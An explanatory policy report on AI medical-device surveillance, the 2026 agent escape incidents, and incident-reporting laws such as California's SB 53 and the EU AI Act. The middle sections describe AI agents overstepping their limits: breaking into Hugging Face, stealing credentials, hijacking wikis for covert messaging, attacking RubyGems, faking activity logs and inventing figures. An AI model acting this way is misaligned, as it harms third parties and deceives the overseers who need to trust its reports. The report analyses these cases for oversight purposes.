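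BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarizes a 2025 study of 4.4 million reports by manufacturers from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% of the reports within 30 days and about 14% late, and two-thirds of the late reports took more than six months. The summary's headline figure of over 1.2 million late reports is higher, but more than half of these had missing or invalid dates, and some of those may have been on time.

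Three manufacturers accounted for over half of the late reports. BD, one of the companies with the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that its reports were late because it had found the events in a review of 2 million old service records, following an inspection in March 2020. If so, BD's late reports made the record more complete, and the events might never have been reported without the inspection.

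For years the FDA also let some manufacturers send quarterly spreadsheets that the public could not see. These covered more than 480,000 injuries and malfunctions in 2017, according to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*. The agency announced the end of the program in 2019 but kept granting exemptions that it did not publish, as Kenner (2026) reported in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*.

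Manufacturers now file these summary reports in MAUDE, where a single entry can cover many events. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) reports that manufacturers filed 6,308 summaries covering 159,503 events from July 2019 to June 2025, and that 55% of the summaries were late. In 423 summaries, the manufacturer had entered "1" as the number of events, and such errors hid 11,902 events from anyone who relied on that field.

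High-risk devices accounted for 91% of the events in the summaries, and most AI devices are in lower risk classes, so the summaries may have distorted the AI figures only slightly so far. But since 2018, another program has let manufacturers of many lower-risk devices bundle malfunction reports, and 552 of the 903 AI devices that Ren and colleagues studied were eligible for it.

### Searching health records for harm

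In addition to reports of harm from drugs, the FDA uses Sentinel, a network of insurers and health organizations that search their own records when the agency asks. The FDA might ask how many patients had a stroke within 90 days of starting one drug, and how many did after starting another drug for the same condition. Each member sends back totals, which the FDA combines.

The search counts strokes in patients who took the drug, even if nobody suspects the drug caused them. It also shows how many patients took the drug, so the FDA can calculate a rate. The manufacturer does not control the data. An editorial published with the 2025 study of late reports called for this kind of active surveillance of medical devices, using data from routine care.

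For AI, the hardest part would be finding out who was exposed. An insurance claim identifies the drug a pharmacy dispensed, but a patient's record may not mention that software helped to read a scan, let alone which version. Devices have standard identifiers, but in 2021 the FDA had not finished introducing them or linked them to MAUDE, as the cardiologist Rita Redberg complained in MassDevice's *Study*. In October 2026 an editorial in The BMJ still called for standardized identification and links to patient registries, according to UA.News' *55% of US summary medical device reports filed late*.

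The version matters because software can change while its name stays the same. Since 2024, FDA guidance has let manufacturers describe planned updates to an AI model and then make them without a new application, as *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* explains.

Suppose a group of hospitals uses a program to read 200,000 chest scans. The hospitals install an update at different times, and the old and new versions each read half of the scans. Within two years, doctors find lung cancer in 200 patients marked as clear by the old version and 300 marked as clear by the new one. If the records include the version, the hospitals can see that the new version missed 50% more cancers, a difference far too large to be chance. Without that information, they see only a total of 500 missed cancers and can't compare the two versions.

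They would also have to check that the two groups of patients were similar, and record the program's output and whether the doctor followed it. Even then, the answer would take two years. Active surveillance would work faster for harms that show up within days, such as a missed stroke.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers update the FDA every quarter on changes to an AI device's training data and conditions of use, and test whether the device treats similar patients alike. These updates and tests would reveal problems that reports on single patients cannot, and sooner than health records could, but the manufacturer would again write the record.

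### The FDA's position on monitoring

The FDA accepts that AI devices need attention after they go on sale. In 2025 it published draft guidance on managing AI software throughout its life. A 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, includes possible ways to monitor them in use, and the agency took comments until October 19. The FDA can also order a manufacturer to monitor a particular device. But guidance and discussion papers are not binding, so the main legal requirement for all AI devices is still to report injuries and malfunctions.

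The agency may also lack the staff to do much more. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up with the AI devices seeking approval. Fifteen of the 40 AI scientists in the division for imaging, diagnostics and software had been laid off or had left, according to Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket*. A spokesperson for the health department, which includes the FDA, said it was looking to increase capacity.

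## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and who noticed them

Carmakers and medical device makers must report certain failures to a federal agency. But American law did not require OpenAI and Anthropic to tell the public when, in 2026, AI agents they were training or testing acted without permission on other people's computers and websites. Even California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the most serious case, a break-in at another company, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. These incidents show what people outside a developer can notice when no reporting system covers a failure.

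### The intrusion into Hugging Face

From July 9 to 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and broke into some of the systems behind it. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a research model for internal use, which did most of the hacking. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they reached it and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They took passwords and other credentials, some private data and four private collections of code.

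Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company uses a language model to pick out real warnings from its security data, and that several warnings together revealed the break-in. The agents spread through the company's systems over a weekend. Their last recorded action came on Monday, July 13, after the security team cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

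Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents. These are only the actions it could recover, mainly from logs the agents left behind, according to a passage skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Nobody could read so many actions quickly, so the company used AI to analyse them. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run on its own computers. An outsider who investigates an AI failure may therefore need AI that no developer can switch off or restrict.

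When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, it knew that the attacker was an AI agent but not which model the agent ran on. It suggested that the agent might be using either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a freely downloadable model without restrictions. Neither was right, since the model's developer had removed the safeguards itself for a test.

The table shows when each company learned what, from Hugging Face's disclosure, noze's timeline and OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

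| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| June 27 | | Staff trace a security alert to agents in a hacking test and let the test continue |
| July 5 to 7 | | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, make repairs and resume hacking tests |
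| By July 13 | Detects the intrusion and cuts the agents off | |
| July 16 | Announces the intrusion | |
| July 17 | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | | Receives an alert about agents on its own systems |
| July 20 | Confirms that it had already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored |
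| July 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" and that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. But OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. According to the technical report, the alert of July 19 concerned what agents were doing on OpenAI's computers that day, almost a week after Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion.

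Each company held part of the evidence that connected the two events. OpenAI had the stolen credentials, and Hugging Face could recognize them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. It isn't clear when Hugging Face found that name, but it did not name OpenAI in its July 16 disclosure.

OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before anyone else could have. On June 27 its staff knew that agents in a hacking test were leaving messages for each other and probing the internal network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The company says its incident-response leaders did not understand how significant the messages were, even after the repairs in early July. It concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond faster.

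These admissions are credible because they embarrass OpenAI, but the company selected the evidence. The nonprofit METR (2026) studied the agents' behaviour during the intrusion, but its remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation.

OpenAI's later review also found that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services. They used one to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two. A few more accounts turned up in connection with other tests. OpenAI disclosed these accounts on July 28 and said it was notifying the services' owners.

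### The German wiki

On May 24, 2026, AI agents began posting lists of links on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that any visitor can edit. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). A human moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and cleaned up what looked like spam, according to Willison's *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026).

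The agents returned in much larger numbers on June 16 and made about 13,000 edits within a week. They seem to have been working on research questions with a time limit, and they used the wiki to share answers. On June 19 an agent noticed that someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order and pointed the others to a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. The activity stopped on June 22, apart from a short burst on July 1 and 2.

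Counts of the messages differ. Seetharaman and Satter reported more than 15,000 edits in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, while SiliconANGLE reported roughly 17,000 posts. The agents signed with 3,700 different names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. An agent can use several names, so this figure does not show how many agents took part.

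The moderator had seen the messages within days, but nobody publicly identified them as the work of AI agents until September. Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, found them in late August. Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit. The attack on Hugging Face had prompted the group to look for other agents acting on the internet without permission.

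The researchers tried several methods. In one, they asked the AI model Kimi K3 what kinds of websites an agent with restricted access might still be able to write on. Its answers included early wikis and, when they asked for examples, the software that DseWiki appears to use. After finding the messages, they used the wiki's edit history to rebuild the pages the moderator had deleted.

### The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's

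The researchers had several reasons to believe that OpenAI ran the agents, but none was conclusive alone. The edits came too fast for people to have made them, and the questions resembled those that AI companies use to train and test models. That suggested an AI developer was responsible but didn't show which one.

About half the agents had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OAIResearchMar26", but anyone can choose such a name, and language models sometimes misidentify their maker. Much of the activity also came from computers in Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to public server logs. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, as do many other customers. The strongest evidence of a link to OpenAI was that people there had apparently visited the wiki repeatedly. An impostor could hardly have arranged those visits, and OpenAI staff had little other reason to visit an almost abandoned German wiki.

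The researchers published their report on September 4. An OpenAI spokesperson would not say that day whether the agents were the company's, according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026). The company said it had not been able to review the findings before publication. The next day, it confirmed that its agents had used wikis as message boards, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports.

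The researchers acknowledged gaps in their account of what the agents had done, and even after the confirmation they did not know how the agents had found this particular wiki. Willison suggests that training may have rewarded agents for using the wiki, so that later agents already knew to look there. Only OpenAI has the training records that could confirm this.

### When OpenAI knew about the wiki

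OpenAI has not said when it discovered the messages. The earliest evidence that it knew about them dates from around the time they stopped. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on June 22, but the messages might have stopped because a training run ended that day.

The visits to the wiki are better evidence, although reports differ on their timing. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI. Seetharaman and Satter wrote that the visits came after the episode. Both accounts could be right if the visits came between the main burst of edits in June and the short one in early July. The visits show that somebody at OpenAI had found the site, but not that the company's leaders knew what had happened there.

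On September 4, Reuters cited insiders who said OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago". Five days later, the same two reporters wrote that the company had kept it quiet for months. TechCrunch reported that the agents apparently worked for over a month without OpenAI's knowledge. That is consistent with either version, because the agents made their first test edits, on another wiki, on May 11.

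NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI later said it had not disclosed the wiki activity because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. That explanation describes a decision not to publish, so OpenAI must have known about the wiki before the researchers made it public. Someone at the company probably knew by early July.

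The European Commission may have a more exact answer. It confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki but would not say when the report arrived.

### The attack on RubyGems

RubyGems distributes code packages for the Ruby programming language. On May 11, new accounts began to appear every two or three minutes and upload packages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI agents hacked a software service before the Hugging Face incident*. RubyGems' security team noticed quickly, and a member announced "a major malicious attack" on May 12. The service stopped accepting new accounts for four days.

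Security researchers could examine the packages but could not work out their purpose. Many had collected documents from British local government websites. Anyone could already read these documents, so a criminal would have had little reason to steal them. Nobody publicly pointed out at the time that an agent trying to finish a research task with restricted internet access would have had good reason to collect them.

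On September 11, Nightingale's researchers attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or listed it as their author, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. That is weak evidence by itself, but the agents had also accessed 49 of the same files as the agents on the German wiki and used the same web service to retrieve pages. OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

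OpenAI confirmed this attribution too. It said the agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet and retrieve public information, and described their tasks as benign. The researchers found that agents had also tried to steal users' access keys. Willison (2026) notes in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that it is unclear whether they succeeded.

People in the RubyGems community told Nightingale that OpenAI had never informed them of its role. According to Willison, OpenAI either failed to find the attack in its own records, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, or found it and decided not to tell the victim. The public evidence does not show which is true. If OpenAI failed to find it, then a developer can overlook a four-day disruption of another organization's service even when it holds the logs of the agents that caused it.

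### The search for more sites

The researchers published their data with the wiki report, and others began searching within hours. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Other people looked for identical text posted around the same time, or for work on the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer is in Iowa.

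By September 9 there were several overlapping lists of affected sites:

| Who searched | Sites found besides DseWiki |
|---|---|
| Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers | At least 14 |
| Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI | 18 |
| Von Arx's group | 23 |

The last two figures come from Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. They reviewed the work of six investigators or groups and could not verify every site, but everyone they spoke to put the number above ten. Many sites appear on more than one investigator's or group's list, so the counts cannot be added together. Some of the listed sites probably have nothing to do with OpenAI.

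Most of the sites were obscure, and most of the finds were small. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes close to 30 edits that agents made on a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. At Vanderbilt University, a public page of web statistics happened to record the addresses that agents had requested, which showed that they had been looking for crime data. Without that page, only the university's staff could have seen the requests.

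The evidence of who ran the agents was weaker for these sites than for the German wiki. Axios reported that volunteers had not traced most of the sites on the Swarmchasers' list to any company, and that much of the evidence lacked independent confirmation. Volunteers can read what an agent posted but usually cannot see who was running it. OpenAI could compare the messages with its own logs, but it did not directly answer when Reuters asked how many sites its agents had used.

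The site owners were also little help. Several did not reply to Reuters, and some may no longer check sites they set up many years ago. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, said OpenAI had not contacted him. The operator of one of those wikis, DseWiki, had spent hours cleaning up.

### What developers found in their own records

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion led Anthropic to re-examine its own hacking tests. On July 30, Anthropic reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. A misconfigured test environment had let the models onto the open internet, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in early September.

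Anthropic had the evidence of the first three intrusions before July, but it publicly identified them only after another company's failure gave it a reason to look. Other companies may have the same reason to look. Engadget reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all attributed escapes by their agents to a misconfiguration by the same testing partner, Irregular. When KQED examined the Hugging Face case in July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such escapes, so Meta's earlier silence did not show that its agents had stayed contained.

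On September 16, OpenAI published six reports on unexpected behaviour by its models, together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the dates on which OpenAI discovered some of these cases. The company found one on August 9 and another on July 9, 38 and 69 days before publication. It found others on May 25, 114 days before publication. In one of these, a model used somebody's exposed access key without permission and then invented the figures it had failed to find.

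Under OpenAI's new framework, any employee can flag a case for investigation. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that the company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. It has no fixed timetable for complex cases, which may well include the most serious ones. OpenAI also decides which cases to publish, and it said that the first six did not include every case it knew about.

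### Which failures leave public traces

Attributing an event usually took much longer than noticing it. The public learned of OpenAI's role eight days after Hugging Face stopped the intrusion. The corresponding delay was 94 days for the German wiki, counted from the moderator's first cleanup, and 122 days for RubyGems. Hugging Face learned who was responsible quickly partly because OpenAI happened to be investigating related activity the same week. RubyGems also had a capable security team, but no similar coincidence helped it.

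Searches of the public internet can shorten these delays, but only when agents write something publicly visible. An agent that only reads a website leaves an entry in a server log, which the owner rarely publishes. OpenAI discovered through its own review the two accounts that its agents only read from during the Hugging Face incident.

Even public messages are easy to miss on a busy site. The thousands of edits stood out because the wiki normally received two a year, and they would have been much less conspicuous on one that receives thousands a day. Attribution also depended on the many agents that put OpenAI's name in their signatures. Some of the agents' messages discussed how to mask their behaviour. If agents consistently masked it, investigators would lose much of the evidence they relied on in 2026.

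The volunteers also started their searches from names, phrases and questions that OpenAI's agents had used, so they were likely to find more of OpenAI's agents and to miss those of other companies. The long list of sites linked to OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that its agents misbehave more often than its competitors' agents.

OpenAI warned that its six reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs. The volunteers' lists do not either, because outsiders do not know how many tasks OpenAI gave its agents in May and June 2026.

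## Incident reporting laws for the largest AI developers

The public learned about the agent incidents of 2026 from victims, outside researchers and what the developers chose to publish, even though several governments had already passed laws to obtain such information. In July 2025, according to Wei and Heim, only China and the European Union required incident reports on general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. California passed a reporting law that September, and New York and Illinois followed. Under the American and European laws, the developer writes the report, as car companies do for NHTSA. The laws differ mainly in how much harm an event must do before anyone has to report it.

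### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires all these developers to report "critical safety incidents", but only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, face a fine for failing to report.

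The fine is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature. A car company that hides crashes from NHTSA risks a fine of up to about $139 million.

A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report to Cal OES only has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

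According to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, members of the public can also report incidents through the same online portal. This is the only part of SB 53 that could produce a record the developer doesn't write. But Cal OES must review developers' reports and doesn't have to review the public's. An outsider would also have trouble filling in the form. For example, when Hugging Face announced that its systems had been broken into, it did not know whose model had carried out the attack, and the moderator of the German wiki apparently thought he was deleting spam.

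All the reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, Cal OES must send the governor and the legislature an annual summary that combines the incidents it has reviewed and removes the names. If the first summary contains no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether none occurred or some went unreported.

Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential too.

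### Applying the definition to Hugging Face

Much of SB 53 depends on its definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
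- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The table compares the Hugging Face intrusion with each of the four kinds of critical safety incident. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

| Kind of incident | Does the intrusion qualify? |
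|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or is injured | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | No, because the damage was far below the threshold |
| A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured | No, because nobody was hurt, although OpenAI did lose control |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

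A press release on the California State Senate website of Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report. The enacted text is narrower, and a loss of control without an injury is reportable only if it meets the conditions for deception.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examine those conditions one at a time. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, but the public evidence in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence is stronger now, because METR reported in late August that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the local news site Mission Local.

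Under the second condition, SB 53 excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of test, but the text supports Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading.

They consider the last condition the hardest to meet. The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is one of the routes to catastrophe that SB 53 lists. But the intrusion must also be evidence that a disaster on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage has become materially more likely. SB 53 provides no method for judging this, and someone could reasonably argue either side.

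The state has taken the narrow view. On August 10, more than two weeks before METR published its evidence about the logs, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Cal OES also told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover the German wiki or the unauthorized access by Anthropic's and Meta's models.

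A report under SB 53 would not have informed the public any sooner. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident on July 20 and announced its role the next day. If its 15 days started on July 20, its confidential report to Cal OES would not have been due until August 4. A wider definition of a reportable incident would have made more difference in the wiki and RubyGems cases, which OpenAI did not disclose until researchers had published their findings.

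According to Arnold and Llerena, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California's law does, so an incident outside California's definition is also outside the other two. New York has a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to Foxxe Labs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark*, but that doesn't help with incidents the definition excludes.

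### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold for harm. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones, which could contribute to large-scale harm such as a chemical attack. Their providers must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes this duty and notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

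According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. There is no billion-dollar minimum, but companies have complained that much of the wording is vague. It is unclear, for example, how much damage to a company's servers counts as serious harm to property.

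A voluntary code of practice sets firmer deadlines. Signatories have five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI has signed the whole code. TNW points out that no deadline clearly applies when a model misbehaves without doing measurable damage, as happened on the wiki.

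Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine them for supplying incomplete information, which gives it a way to challenge vague reports.

Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. The Digital Omnibus on AI has since amended the AI Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that obligations for the main group of high-risk systems now begin on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by their own EU safety rules begin on August 2, 2028.

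Orrick does not list a separate date for Article 73. Since the duty to report incidents applies only to high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect until the other obligations begin. Once it applies, it could capture some failures that the FDA's reports on medical devices miss. According to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, a malfunction under the draft guidance can be a misclassification or a significant drop in accuracy. The provider would still have to connect the malfunction to serious harm.

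The Omnibus also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems whose underlying model was built by the same provider. The Office will receive the serious incident reports for those systems.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission

Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them privately of the July incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials expected more information and had not yet decided whether to follow up formally.

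It is less certain that OpenAI reported the German wiki. On September 7, in remarks about the wiki, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI and was examining it. His words, as quoted in EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, don't identify the incident, and he declined to say when the report had arrived. TNW and other outlets took the report to be about the wiki.

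On September 18, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face intrusion but not the wiki. Regnier may therefore have been referring to the Hugging Face report. A Commission spokesperson also told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about the attack and was in contact with the company.

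If Euractiv is right, the AI Office received a formal report on only one of OpenAI's three best-known incidents, the one that did the most obvious damage. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, which would fit OpenAI's explanation that the wiki activity was not a security incident. Another possible explanation for the missing RubyGems report is that OpenAI did not know what its agents had done until the researchers published their findings.

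The AI Office can also demand information from companies. By September 1, the Commission had sent formal requests to more than 30 AI providers, EFE reports. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the AI Office had asked companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, reports that the AI Office sent both companies requests about the July incidents because it had found their voluntary disclosures insufficient.

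These requests may prove more useful than the reports, because the AI Office chooses the questions and can fine a company that answers incompletely, whereas a developer decides what to put in its own report. However, the office must first know that there is something to ask about.

### Does the duty cover unreleased models?

An internal research model that OpenAI had never released did most of the hacking at Hugging Face. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the case as a test of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting duty, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on it. The most demanding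 tests of a model usually happen before its release, so under this reading the duty would not apply when a developer knows least about how the model behaves.

However, Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and agents that break into a working company are arguably operating in such conditions. A Commission official also told Euronews that the AI Act can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), concludes that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

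The Commission has a stronger argument for a duty to report in this case because GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part. The argument would be much weaker if the unreleased model had acted alone. The Commission could settle the matter through guidance, as Küsters proposes, and should do so before a developer has an incident it does not want to report.

California's law covers developers as soon as they begin a large enough training run, so it does not have this gap for models in training. However, its definition of an incident excludes most of what those models have done so far.

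### How many reports have authorities received?

Neither California nor the European Commission has published a count of the incident reports it has received. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She may have meant more than incident reporting, because SB 53 also requires developers to publish safety plans and follow them.

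The share of AI failures that these laws capture is therefore unknown. California's law apparently excluded, by design, all the agent incidents that became public in 2026, since state officials and the press found none that met its definition. The EU's law captured more of them, but a private briefing is not the same as a formal report, and outsiders can read neither. Neither system yet provides public evidence on whether AI failures are becoming more frequent.

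### The case for a narrow duty and the case for a wide one

Narrow reporting duties have advantages. AI models often misbehave in tests. Arnold and Llerena, for example, cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If developers had to report every attempt, officials might overlook a dangerous case among thousands of trivial ones.

Publishing a detailed account of how an agent broke out of a test environment could also help an attacker until the developer fixes the flaw. California's legislature gave a similar reason for keeping incident reports confidential.

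The cost to small companies is a weaker argument, because SB 53 applies only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. A start-up that can pay for that much computing can also pay someone to fill in a form with four entries. OpenAI (2025) raised the cost concern in a letter to Newsom, which warned against state rules that would hold back American AI companies and argued that early-stage teams often cannot absorb the costs.

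Arnold and Llerena argue for a broader duty to report. A reporting law is more useful for events that reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, such as the theft of a model or a loss of control, than for a case where a model kills 50 people, which the government will hear about anyway. The current definition also requires the developer to judge whether a model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk rose, though reports are needed largely to answer such questions.

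They would limit the reporting burden by setting shorter deadlines for more dangerous incidents. A developer could send a brief notice while still containing an incident and explain it fully later, and could combine less urgent cases in periodic summaries. They would also give agencies power to investigate, because a short description is not enough to establish details such as how hard it was to escape the test environment or how long OpenAI took to notice.

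The case for widening California's definition is stronger, mostly because its reports are short. NHTSA expects to screen more than 9,000 crash reports a year with the work of three or four people. If developers sent Cal OES 1,000 reports a year and each took two hours, one person could read them all. That person might be hard to hire, because understanding an agent's behaviour requires rarer skills than reading a crash report, but the number of reports alone is a poor reason for a threshold that excludes almost all incidents.

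A wider reporting duty would still need a clear boundary. A duty to report "any unauthorized access to a computer outside the developer's control" would cover the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases without covering every cheat in a test. It might miss the German wiki case, because anyone could edit the wiki, so lawmakers would also need to cover agents that write to outside websites against their instructions.

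### OpenAI's proposals and its own disclosures

OpenAI now favours a stronger SB 53, though it lobbied against the bill in 2025. In a post on August 21, it proposed that California require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for signs of serious trouble, such as hacking into other computers or reading confidential data. The post also called for stricter cybersecurity throughout development. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports an objection from Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, that the cost of such monitoring could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. Kimura nevertheless accepts that the safeguards may be necessary.

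The proposal deserves attention whatever the motive behind it, because it covers finding incidents as well as reporting them. OpenAI has said its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company under commercial pressure has a reason to skip such work unless its competitors must do it too.

After the wiki became public, OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. OpenAI published it on September 16, 11 days after acknowledging the wiki incident. The framework covers far more than SB 53 because it includes incidents in which nobody was hurt. In one of the first six reports, a model that could not find the information it needed for a citation uploaded a file to the internet and then tried to cite it.

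OpenAI's senior safety staff decide which cases need investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The company says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government. Gulf News reports that complex cases have no fixed timetable, and that these include cases in which OpenAI may need to notify a third party. The cases that matter most to outsiders may therefore take the longest to become public.

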